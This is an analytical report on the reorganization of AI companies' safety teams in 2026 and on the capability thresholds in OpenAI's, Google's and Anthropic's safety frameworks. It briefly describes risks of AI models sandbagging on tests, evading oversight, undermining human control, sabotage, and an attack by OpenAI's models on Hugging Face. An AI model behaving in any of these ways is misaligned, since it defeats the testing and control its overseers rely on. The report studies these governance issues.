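| Haley and colleagues | Staffing, skills, surveillance and feedback | Hospital infections | 32% reduction with an effective program |
| Aebi and colleagues | Risk officer reported to the board, the chief executive or neither | Stock returns and profit in the crisis | Better under the board, worse under the chief executive |
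| Ellul and Yerramilli | Risk officer's rank and pay, and board oversight | Tail risk, bad loans, returns | Better with a higher index |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | The law forced banks to add a committee or risk officer | Stock volatility and tail risk | No clear effect |

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether reporting to the board makes auditors more willing to call a risk high. The bank study by Aebi and colleagues supports reporting to the board, but it is based on 13 banks with the relevant reporting lines. The hospital and index studies have more data and found benefits from staffing, feedback, pay and active oversight. Changing who a safety unit reports to would not necessarily improve any of these, and a company could improve them all without doing so.

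The outcomes also measure different things. A risk rating is an opinion, and a higher one is better only if the risk really is high, whereas an infection is actual harm. A stock return measures what shareholders gained or lost, so a safety unit that stopped a profitable but harmful product could lower returns.

None of these studies records the stage at which safety staff intervened. The nearest substitute is how many risky mortgage securities each bank held in the crisis, since a risk manager who objects before a purchase can prevent it. Ellul and Yerramilli at first found that banks with a higher risk management index held fewer of these securities. But the largest banks held disproportionately many, and when they adjusted for bank size more flexibly, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

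### What a sound test would need

A sound test would change a safety unit's reporting line but not its staff, budget or mandate. Chance or an outside rule would determine which units moved, so that committed leaders did not all end up in one group. Researchers would measure the share of hazards the company fixed at the design stage and the types of hazard the unit raised.

It would also need a lot of companies. Suppose that moving the unit raises that share by 10 percentage points, and that the share varies between companies with a standard deviation of 20 points. The usual formula for the number of companies in each group is:

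n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 10² ≈ 63

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The test would therefore need about 126 companies, far more than the number that develop frontier AI. If each company's share were also measured before the change, and that earlier share had a correlation of 0.8 with the later one, adjusting for it would cut the requirement to about 46 companies, or 23 per group.

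Recording more hazards at each company is a poor substitute for studying more companies, because hazards at one company share the same leaders and culture. Suppose 20 companies each record 50 hazards, and differences between companies account for a fifth of the variation in outcomes. Those 1,000 hazards would provide about as much information as 93 independent ones. The Swedish hospital comparison had a similar weakness, since its recommendations came in batches.

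The evidence on Boeing comes from interviews and surveys at one company, and a statistical comparison of aircraft makers would be difficult because so few build large airliners. Airlines would be easier to compare because there are many more of them, and US rules let each one choose whom its safety director reports to. Fatal crashes are too rare to serve as the outcome, so researchers would need another measure, such as how quickly an airline removes a reported hazard.

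A large AI company could run its own test by giving some product teams a safety reviewer who answers to the team's manager and others a reviewer who answers to a separate office. If it planned to move every reviewer anyway, it could choose at random which teams went first. Both groups would have the same chief executive and share much of the same culture, but their reviewers might influence each other, and the result might not apply to other companies.

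Any such test would also have to make sure that moving the unit did not change how well people recorded hazards. SENIC's researchers similarly worried that an infection control program might lead staff to keep better patient records, so that reviewers could find more infections even if no more patients were infected. *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program* describes a separate study at one hospital to check for this. At an AI company, outside reviewers could work from dated design records without knowing whom the safety staff reported to. They would note when someone first raised each hazard, what the company changed, and whether it had already trained the model.

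## Where frontier AI companies have put their safety teams

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also leads research, while Google told about 90 safety staff at DeepMind, its AI lab, that they would move to global affairs, which runs its lobbying and public policy. Each company chose which teams to move and changed several other things at about the same time, so neither case isolates the effect of changing whom safety teams report to. Still, evidence from other industries is relevant to the reasons executives gave for both moves and to critics' objections.

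### OpenAI's short-lived safety teams

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a replacement and divided the work among three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying advanced models safely. Superalignment would study how to align AI that surpasses human intelligence. Preparedness would assess the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind the company's products.

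Two more teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, had names that suggested similar work. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

| Team | Assigned work | Formed | Ended | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Aligning AI that surpasses humans | 2023 | May 2024 | Both leaders left |
| Preparedness | Assessing models for catastrophic risks | By December 2023 | Disputed | Leads for each subject report to the head of safety |
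| AGI Readiness | Readiness for AGI | Unknown | October 2024 | Its leader left and other teams absorbed it |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission and the impact of AI | September 2024 | By February 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams |

OpenAI's Superalignment team would have looked powerful on an organization chart. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led it with the researcher Jan Leike, and the company pledged it 20% of its computing power, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. But Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, cites a report that the team never got the promised computing power. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike complained about the company's priorities when he resigned. Reporting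 to a different boss would have helped the team only if that boss had been willing to give it the computing power.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage told Fortune (2024) that some of the work would go to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but did not specify how the company was redeploying the other staff. A company that reassigns a closed team's staff can still lose part of the team's work if their new managers give them other tasks, but outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here.

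The name of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was a poor guide to its mandate. In a statement quoted by Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* likewise describes a team that promoted the mission. By either description, its closure removed little or no research on controlling advanced AI, although TNW and Gizmodo both treat the team as the successor to Superalignment. Counting OpenAI's "alignment" teams by name would therefore overstate how much alignment research the company lost when the team closed.

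### Preparedness and its three heads

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, was the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team. The company reassigned him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, without a public announcement. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work.

Candela gave up the post in about March 2025 to become, in his words, "an intern" on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI told Obsolete at the time that it had spread preparedness work across several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. It said it had also moved all safety governance to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safeguards to company leaders. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, whose leadership was meant to rotate yearly.

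The press reported the end of Preparedness more than a year later. In the meantime, OpenAI looked for another head. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, advertised the job in December 2025 and called it "a stressful job". His post listed concerns about users' mental health, cybersecurity, biological capabilities and systems that can improve themselves.

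The mention of mental health is surprising because Preparedness had worked on catastrophic risks. Families had sued OpenAI that year over deaths and delusions they linked to ChatGPT, and Altman may have been widening the job in response. If so, harm that occurred after release changed the mandate of a team that did most of its work before release. However, a social media post is weak evidence of what the job involved day to day.

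In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to head Preparedness. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* describes the job as broad, covering the safe development of increasingly powerful systems as well as their deployment. Scandinaro held it for about five months. Preparedness had had three heads in under three years, and the post seems to have been empty for the roughly ten months between Candela and Scandinaro.

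### Safety moves under research

*OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), published in WIRED on July 10, is the fullest account of the merger. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

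*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical Substack post, adds that Glaese reports to Chen. So a safety researcher's complaint about a training run would go through Jain and Glaese to Chen, the executive in charge of all research. OpenAI's safety teams are now embedded units in the sense used for Boeing and the hospitals, at least in their reporting line.

Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. If a full set of safety tests takes three weeks, for example, it fills a quarter of a 12-week release cycle but three-quarters of a four-week one. A company speeding up in this way has to shorten the tests, start them earlier or remove more hazards during training. A safety team that works alongside the people training the models is better placed to do the last two.

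The shorter cycle also puts more pressure on Glaese, who now has to weigh a safety team's request for another week against research plans she is also responsible for. Leveson advised keeping safety within engineering but away from managers who answer for the schedule, and the new arrangement follows only the first half of that advice. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, leads the product teams, so some of the deadline pressure may come from outside Glaese's department, but it would still reach her.

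### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the risks it covered, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

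OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on August 18. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget then apologized for its earlier article and said it understood that the only change to the team was Scandinaro's departure as head. The Next Web added the denial above its own article but left the text unchanged, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

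The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. In both, senior people handle separate subjects and Scandinaro has a different job, which The Next Web describes as work on AI that recursively improves itself. The accounts differ partly over what counts as disbanding a team whose work OpenAI had already spread across several others in 2025.

The two accounts differ on whom the people responsible for each subject answer to. The Next Web took the original report to mean that they work "inside the teams shipping the product". If so, the person who assesses cyber risk might depend for a promotion on someone whose model would fail the assessment. On OpenAI's account, that person answers to Jain, a safety manager, and shares a boss with the researchers only at Glaese's level. This gives the assessor some protection, though less than a separate office would. The protection may also be only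 formal for a while, as Boeing's new reporting lines were for some engineers.

Even on OpenAI's account, there may now be no one whose main job is to think about catastrophic risk as a whole. Jain could do it along with everything else in safety, and so could the Safety Advisory Group. But Heidecke has left, Scandinaro has changed jobs, and Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, has left too. Under this arrangement, the easiest hazards to miss would be those that span two subjects. For example, if a model used its cyber skills to get more computing power for improving itself, the lead for each subject could reasonably expect the other to deal with it.

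The three subjects the spokesperson listed do not include users' mental health, which Altman had included in the December job announcement. Other staff may well work on it, in which case OpenAI took the problem out of the preparedness job within eight months of putting it there. Otherwise, no one at OpenAI is responsible for that risk any more.

### The people who left

Leadership changes complicate any before-and-after comparison at OpenAI. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. John Schulman, who led alignment work, left for Anthropic that August, followed by Brundage in October and Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, in November. In the summer of 2026, Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment and then become "chief futurist", left within days of Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that Agarwal left in July and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics,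 left after less than a year.

Lower-ranking staff also left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products. The count is one former employee's estimate, and no later count is available to show whether OpenAI has since rebuilt the group.

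The departures have several explanations. Leike blamed the company's priorities, Brundage cited limits on what he could publish, and Candela said he wanted to write code again. A source told Axios that the wider wave of executive exits in 2026 was an overdue removal of weak leaders. Some of the people who left may therefore have been good at the job but lacked support, while others may have been weak leaders.

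The exits make it almost impossible to separate the effect of the July merger from the effect of new managers. As at the Swedish hospital, a change of manager may matter more than the manager's position. OpenAI's safety work might also suffer for some months because the upheaval breaks up working relationships, even if research is the right place for it.

### Google moves its responsibility team out of DeepMind

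Google has moved its responsibility staff back and forth. Its Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. It had stopped the release of image generators and voice synthesis algorithms that people could have used for deepfakes. In 2022 Google moved the team into the compliance unit of global affairs. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, originally a WIRED article, says Google wanted "more centralized governance across all Google product areas", and that some team members feared the move would bias RESIN's work.

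Every project at Google had to pass a privacy review, but most teams did not have to ask for RESIN's guidance. RESIN had some success in blocking products, but it could only block the ones people showed it, so good relations with product teams were especially valuable.

By contrast, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* in April 2024 that Responsible AI teams in its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other teams into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was spending more on testing AI. Google said these changes made responsibility and accountability clearer.

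The latest move again takes people out of DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported on August 28 that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move to global affairs as part of a wider reorganization in early September. According to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal had seen the internal email announcing it. It is unclear how many of the 90 had come to DeepMind in 2024.

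The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the teams building Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports the same fears about access, independence and the ability to detect threats. Some staff asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused.

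Google reasoned, much as it had in 2022, that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them better shape safety across its models and products. This makes sense for hazards that arise in products, because a harmless model can still do damage in a badly designed companion app. But when a hazard comes from the training data, being near the people who choose the data helps a team much more than being near the other responsibility teams.

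The fear that the team will lose independence seems odd at first, because the team is leaving the department whose models it tests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis had announced in August, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run DeepMind and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, so a safety team within DeepMind ultimately answers to the person who has to ship the product. In global affairs, the team does not answer to him, which Hopkins would consider an improvement.

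But global affairs argues Google's case to lawmakers, which would be harder if Google's own staff found that Gemini harms some of its users. Staff who moved there would face less pressure to launch products but more pressure over what Google admits in public. The psychological research seems more vulnerable to this than the weapons tests. Governments already expect AI companies to test for biological risks, so lobbyists can cite those tests as evidence of responsibility, whereas evidence that a chatbot makes people dependent on it could help someone who is suing the company.

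People who were refused transfers that would have kept them near model development may look for work elsewhere. If they leave, the team will lose some of the knowledge that made its tests useful.

### Who answers to whom

The table gives each unit's most recent placement and the date of that information. Much less is settled about Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI than about OpenAI and Google, so the last row is nearly empty.

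| Company and unit | Head | Answers to | Assigned work | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safety teams | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Deploying advanced models safely (2023 wording; current wording unknown) | July 2026, Zeff |
| OpenAI: Preparedness | Unknown since Scandinaro | Jain | Cyber, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement capabilities | August 2026, Engadget |
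| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Sandhini Agarwal in 2025; now unknown | Company leaders | Recommending safeguards | April 2025, Obsolete |
| OpenAI Foundation: Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter | The Foundation's board | Safety and security practices across OpenAI | After October 2025, OpenAI Foundation |
| Google: responsibility team | Unknown | Global affairs, from September 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests; psychological effects of chatbots | August 2026, Drecksler |
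| Google: Trust and Safety | Unknown | Unknown | Includes AI testing | April 2024, Google |
| Google: safety staff still in DeepMind | Unknown | Ultimately Koray Kavukcuoglu | Unknown | August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis |
| Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |

Some of these entries could already be out of date. Jain was interim head of safety systems in July, and by mid-August OpenAI was calling her its head of safety, which could be a promotion or just a shorter title.

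OpenAI's board safety committee is the unit farthest from the researchers. When the company created it in May 2024, its members included Altman and several employees whose work it would oversee, among them Mądry, Weng and Schulman. That September, Altman left the committee and Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

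Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, is also joining the committee. Directors who have never trained a model have to rely on executives to explain the test results, but Christiano could question them directly. He also advises the US government's center for AI standards, which will lose his help on model evaluations because he will recuse himself from all of them, as well as from matters involving OpenAI.

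### Arguments for embedding and for separation

Chen argued for embedding in a statement to WIRED, saying it was important for safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". Perrow and Leveson would agree that safety work should come earlier, and the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update was the kind of fault that is easiest to fix during training.

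A mostly critical article in The Next Web gives another argument for OpenAI's approach. A central risk team can become the place where a company files warnings without acting on them, because the people writing the assessments are not the ones closest to the models. NASA's safety staff attended the right meetings in 2003 but had no analysis of their own to present. A cyberattack expert who works with a model's trainers every day would at least know what the trainers were building.

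According to TNW, critics argue that a safety team that answers to research managers is less independent and has "less leverage to delay or block a product" than a team with its own reporting line. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* argues that people pay too much attention to how many safety leaders have left OpenAI, and that the structure of the safety function matters more.

Chen is mostly promising influence while a model is being developed, whereas the critics worry mostly about the decision to release it. A company could try to satisfy both by embedding the safety researchers who change models in research teams and keeping the people who judge whether a model is ready separate. On paper, OpenAI has a similar arrangement, with safety teams in research, an advisory group drawn from several departments and a committee of the nonprofit's board. Woods, who distrusts a single central authority,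 would probably like the overlap.

The arrangement works only if the separate bodies learn what the embedded teams know. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee presumably depend on tests by people who answer to Glaese. If Glaese's managers discourage a pessimistic reading of those tests, both bodies will decide independently, but on biased information. An outside evaluator, or a tester who reports directly to Kolter, would reduce that risk.

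Google's responsibility team, by contrast, will be less dependent on the Gemini teams but will probably hear less from them, as happened between Boeing's designers and its unit members. Google could limit the damage by giving the team the right to see early versions of each model and attend the meetings where training is planned. Without such rights, the team will probably end up testing nearly finished models, whatever its staff would prefer.

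In early August 2026, about a month after the merger, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. This is some evidence against the prediction that a safety team under research could not delay anything. But the slowdown came just after the Hugging Face attack, when Woods would expect any company to listen to its safety staff, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision. A delay in a quiet year, over a hazard that had not been in the news, would be stronger evidence.

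### What an organization chart leaves out

A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". If that is right, replacing him changed the unit's power without changing its name, mandate or place on the organization chart. This is one anonymous person's opinion, but people at NASA and Boeing also described influence that depended on individuals.

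Safety teams can also lack time for testing. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, as summarized in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, alleges that the company gave GPT-4o a one-week evaluation before its release in 2024, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time. If these allegations are true, OpenAI's Preparedness team could not get more time even though it had its own name, head and mandate. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, though a company spokesperson suggested that this description was not very fair.

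Outsiders also cannot see what safety staff are allowed to say in public. Brundage gave publishing constraints as one reason for resigning from OpenAI. Helen Toner sat on the company's board, well outside the research department and formally above Altman, but Fortune reports that he still berated her for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI. A junior tester who made the same criticism would have had less protection.

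OpenAI's own staff may not know much more. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. An employee in that position might see a hazard and not know which team to tell. An accurate organization chart would help a little, but Obsolete found that OpenAI's published framework did not even name the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

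A few dated facts would help more in judging the 2026 moves than knowing who the teams now report to. Google could publish how long its responsibility team had each Gemini model before release, for releases before and after September. OpenAI could do the same for its cyber and biological leads, and report how often they requested changes in training and how often they got them. If Chen is right about the merger, OpenAI's leads should now be getting models earlier and making more of their requests before training ends.

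## Which risks the companies' written mandates cover

An AI company's frontier safety framework is the closest thing to a public mandate for its safety teams. These frameworks mostly assign duties to the company rather than to a named team, so the 2026 reorganizations could change who did the work without changing the text.

OpenAI was still applying the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. All three cover severe harms, and the companies address lesser harms through usage rules and other policies.

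### What each threshold triggers

Each framework links capability levels to safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In the table, a "misaligned" model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable.

| Company and category | Threshold | What it triggers | Stage |
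|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biological and chemical | High: helps a novice create a known threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse | Security during development; the rest at the release gate |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity | High: automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model | As above, plus before large-scale internal use |
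| OpenAI: AI self-improvement | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled mid-career assistant | Security controls | Development |
| OpenAI: all three | Critical: a new kind of threat, such as fully automated AI research | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Development |
| Google: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation | Enough help to add harm on a severe scale | Safeguards, a safety case and stronger security | Mostly the release gate |
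| Google: AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates a whole team's work | The same, with the strongest security | Release gate and high-risk internal use |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Might evade basic oversight and undermine human control | Periodic risk assessments | Release gate and high-risk internal use |
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Filters, access controls, attack testing and security | Release gate and response stage |
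| Anthropic: new chemical and biological weapons | Replaces scarce expert knowledge | Similar protections for more uses; advice to policymakers | Release gate and response stage |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier | Published assessments of behavior, monitoring and risk | Mainly internal use |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replaces the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Logging and analysis of AI development, alignment assessments and outside review | Development and internal use |

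The other two companies track cyberattack risks, but Anthropic has no threshold for them. Only Google has a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic can add other risks to its assessments, but an employee who wanted to delay a model because of its hacking ability could not cite a cyber threshold in the company's policy.

Most thresholds take effect just before release. OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model before deployment, and Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. By then, the model has already acquired in training any dangerous ability that the tests find, though the company can still change the model. OpenAI's examples of possible safeguards include monitoring, account bans, and filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which would be a strong measure at the design stage. OpenAI leaves the choice of safeguards open and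 notes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

The companies' mandates require less protection for internal use than for external release. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only before external release, and considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category in which OpenAI's rules trigger safeguards against a misaligned model. A model rated High only for self-improvement would need better protection against theft, but not necessarily safeguards against its own behavior. OpenAI might ask for more if the model could also carry out long tasks without human direction.

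Anthropic publishes its main assessment, a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones, every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI gave faster releases as a reason for moving its safety teams. Faster releases would not shorten the time available for a Risk Report, because its schedule does not depend on them, but a report published after a release cannot prevent that release.

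All three companies also take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google may treat such a model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. A safety team's case for delay may therefore depend on what another company has released.

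### Which harms count as severe

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five conditions:

1. There is a plausible way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm could reach the level that OpenAI calls severe.
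4. The threat is new, meaning that people could not have carried it out in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
5. People would feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

Perrow thought that specialists with little power would come to emphasize hazards they could quantify. Under the second condition, OpenAI tracks only such hazards. This condition is practical, because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI lists dangers that do not yet meet all five conditions as "research categories." These include sandbagging (performing worse on safety tests than in real use), autonomous replication, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI promises to study them and develop tests, but they have no High or Critical thresholds of their own.

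The third and fifth conditions tend to exclude harm that builds up slowly, one person at a time. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice contributed to 200 deaths in a year, each in a separate conversation. That is far fewer than thousands, and the company could retrain the model after the first few deaths. The harm would probably be preventable, but it would fall outside the framework. Emotional dependence on a chatbot and the sycophancy of 2025 fit the conditions poorly for the same reasons. Other staff may still work on such problems, but no threshold requires the company to act.

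### Persuasion leaves the list and comes back

OpenAI used to track persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. In April 2025 it removed the category, saying that persuasion did not meet its conditions for tracking and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised that month's overall revision for its clearer risk categories and attention to newer threats, while others voiced concern about it.

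OpenAI said it would now handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It did not say which teams would do this. Two months earlier, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) had said that its preparedness team identified, forecast and quantified dangerous capabilities. Its platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored how people used the models, took action against violators and passed lessons to the "upstream safety teams". If those assignments still held in April, much of the responsibility for persuasion moved from a team that measured models before release to teams that mostly worked after it.

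There is a case for that move, because a test can show that a model writes persuasive messages, but investigators can see whether someone is using them in a propaganda campaign. OpenAI may also still do part of the work at the design stage, since it can train a model to follow the Model Spec. However, a team that bans accounts cannot make the next model less manipulative unless the people training that model use what the team has learned.

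Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It argues that very costly security is not justified because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Slow harm is hard to fit into OpenAI's fifth condition, but Google included it and treated its slowness as a reason for lighter protection. Google lists manipulation under misuse, so the category would probably still exclude a lonely user who comes to depend on a chatbot without anyone exploiting them.

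Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's written commitments in May 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI wrote it to meet Californian and European law, which is probably why manipulation came back. The framework sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before it. The law does not seem to have moved OpenAI's work on manipulation to an earlier stage of development.

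### What "preparedness" means

In disaster planning, "preparedness" usually means getting ready to respond to an emergency, with drills, stockpiles and evacuation plans, rather than preventing it. OpenAI uses the word this way once in its framework, where a Critical biological capability would commit the company to contributing to "pandemic preparedness". Readers might reasonably expect a team called "Preparedness" to work mostly on emergency response.

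OpenAI gave its Preparedness team a different job. The company based its original framework, from December 2023, on "proactive, science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed", and the first of the framework's five elements was tracking risk through evaluations. In the 2025 version, OpenAI describes itself as preparing for new capabilities, chiefly by building safeguards to prevent them from causing harm. This approach mostly assumes that the capabilities will arrive, and the framework addresses whether to build them mainly at the Critical level.

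The work has also changed under the same title. In 2025 OpenAI gave lower priority to safety drills, the activity closest to the ordinary meaning of preparedness, and put more effort into continuously attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Later that year Altman's job announcement for a head of preparedness mentioned users' mental health, which the framework does not track. Titles also described the work poorly for England's patient safety specialists and OpenAI's Mission Alignment team.

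These cases show that an employer can change the work without changing the title, but a title might still influence who applies or which problems colleagues bring to a team. Researchers could test this by advertising the same job under two titles and asking applicants which risks they would work on first.

### Who recommends and who decides

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
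|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board, where necessary |
| Anthropic | Internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues critique it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports; they receive the rest |
| Google | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers, with escalation procedures | "The appropriate governance function" | Not specified |

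OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and its chair. Members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew, so it could decline to reappoint a member who objects too often. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI explains by saying that the group cannot "filibuster". But besides advising on launches, the group approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could cause severe harm, and decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model. It therefore has some control over which risks the company examines within a category, although leadership decides whether to add a category.

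Anthropic gives more power to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions on training and release, checks whether the policy has enough resources, reviews major contracts and receives reports of violations. This is close to the combination of authority and resources that Woods recommends, though the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. It also does not specify whom the officer reports to, so despite these powers the officer could depend on the chief executive for pay and promotion.

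The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's directors, provides some independence. The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors are already creating similar risks. In April, the trust also gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Staff can report violations to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to at least one board member.

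Google names no committee or officer in the governance section of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on Substack, calls the section "thin" and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment. Google may have clear internal rules, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether the responsibility team that moved to global affairs advises on releases, approves them or only supplies test results.

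Anthropic checks its own compliance, and such checks tend to find lapses in how a policy is carried out. After the policy's first year, the company reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. Anthropic now also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer assesses only whether the company followed its procedures, and so has no reason to ask whether the policy should include a threshold for cyberattacks.

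### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI's highest threshold had its first real test in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had left those safeguards unspecified in 2025.

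OpenAI paused the activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It adds that the company's largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI could argue that it had now specified the safeguards, so work that met them could go on. A critic could answer that a company that writes the missing standard during a halt also decides how long the halt lasts.

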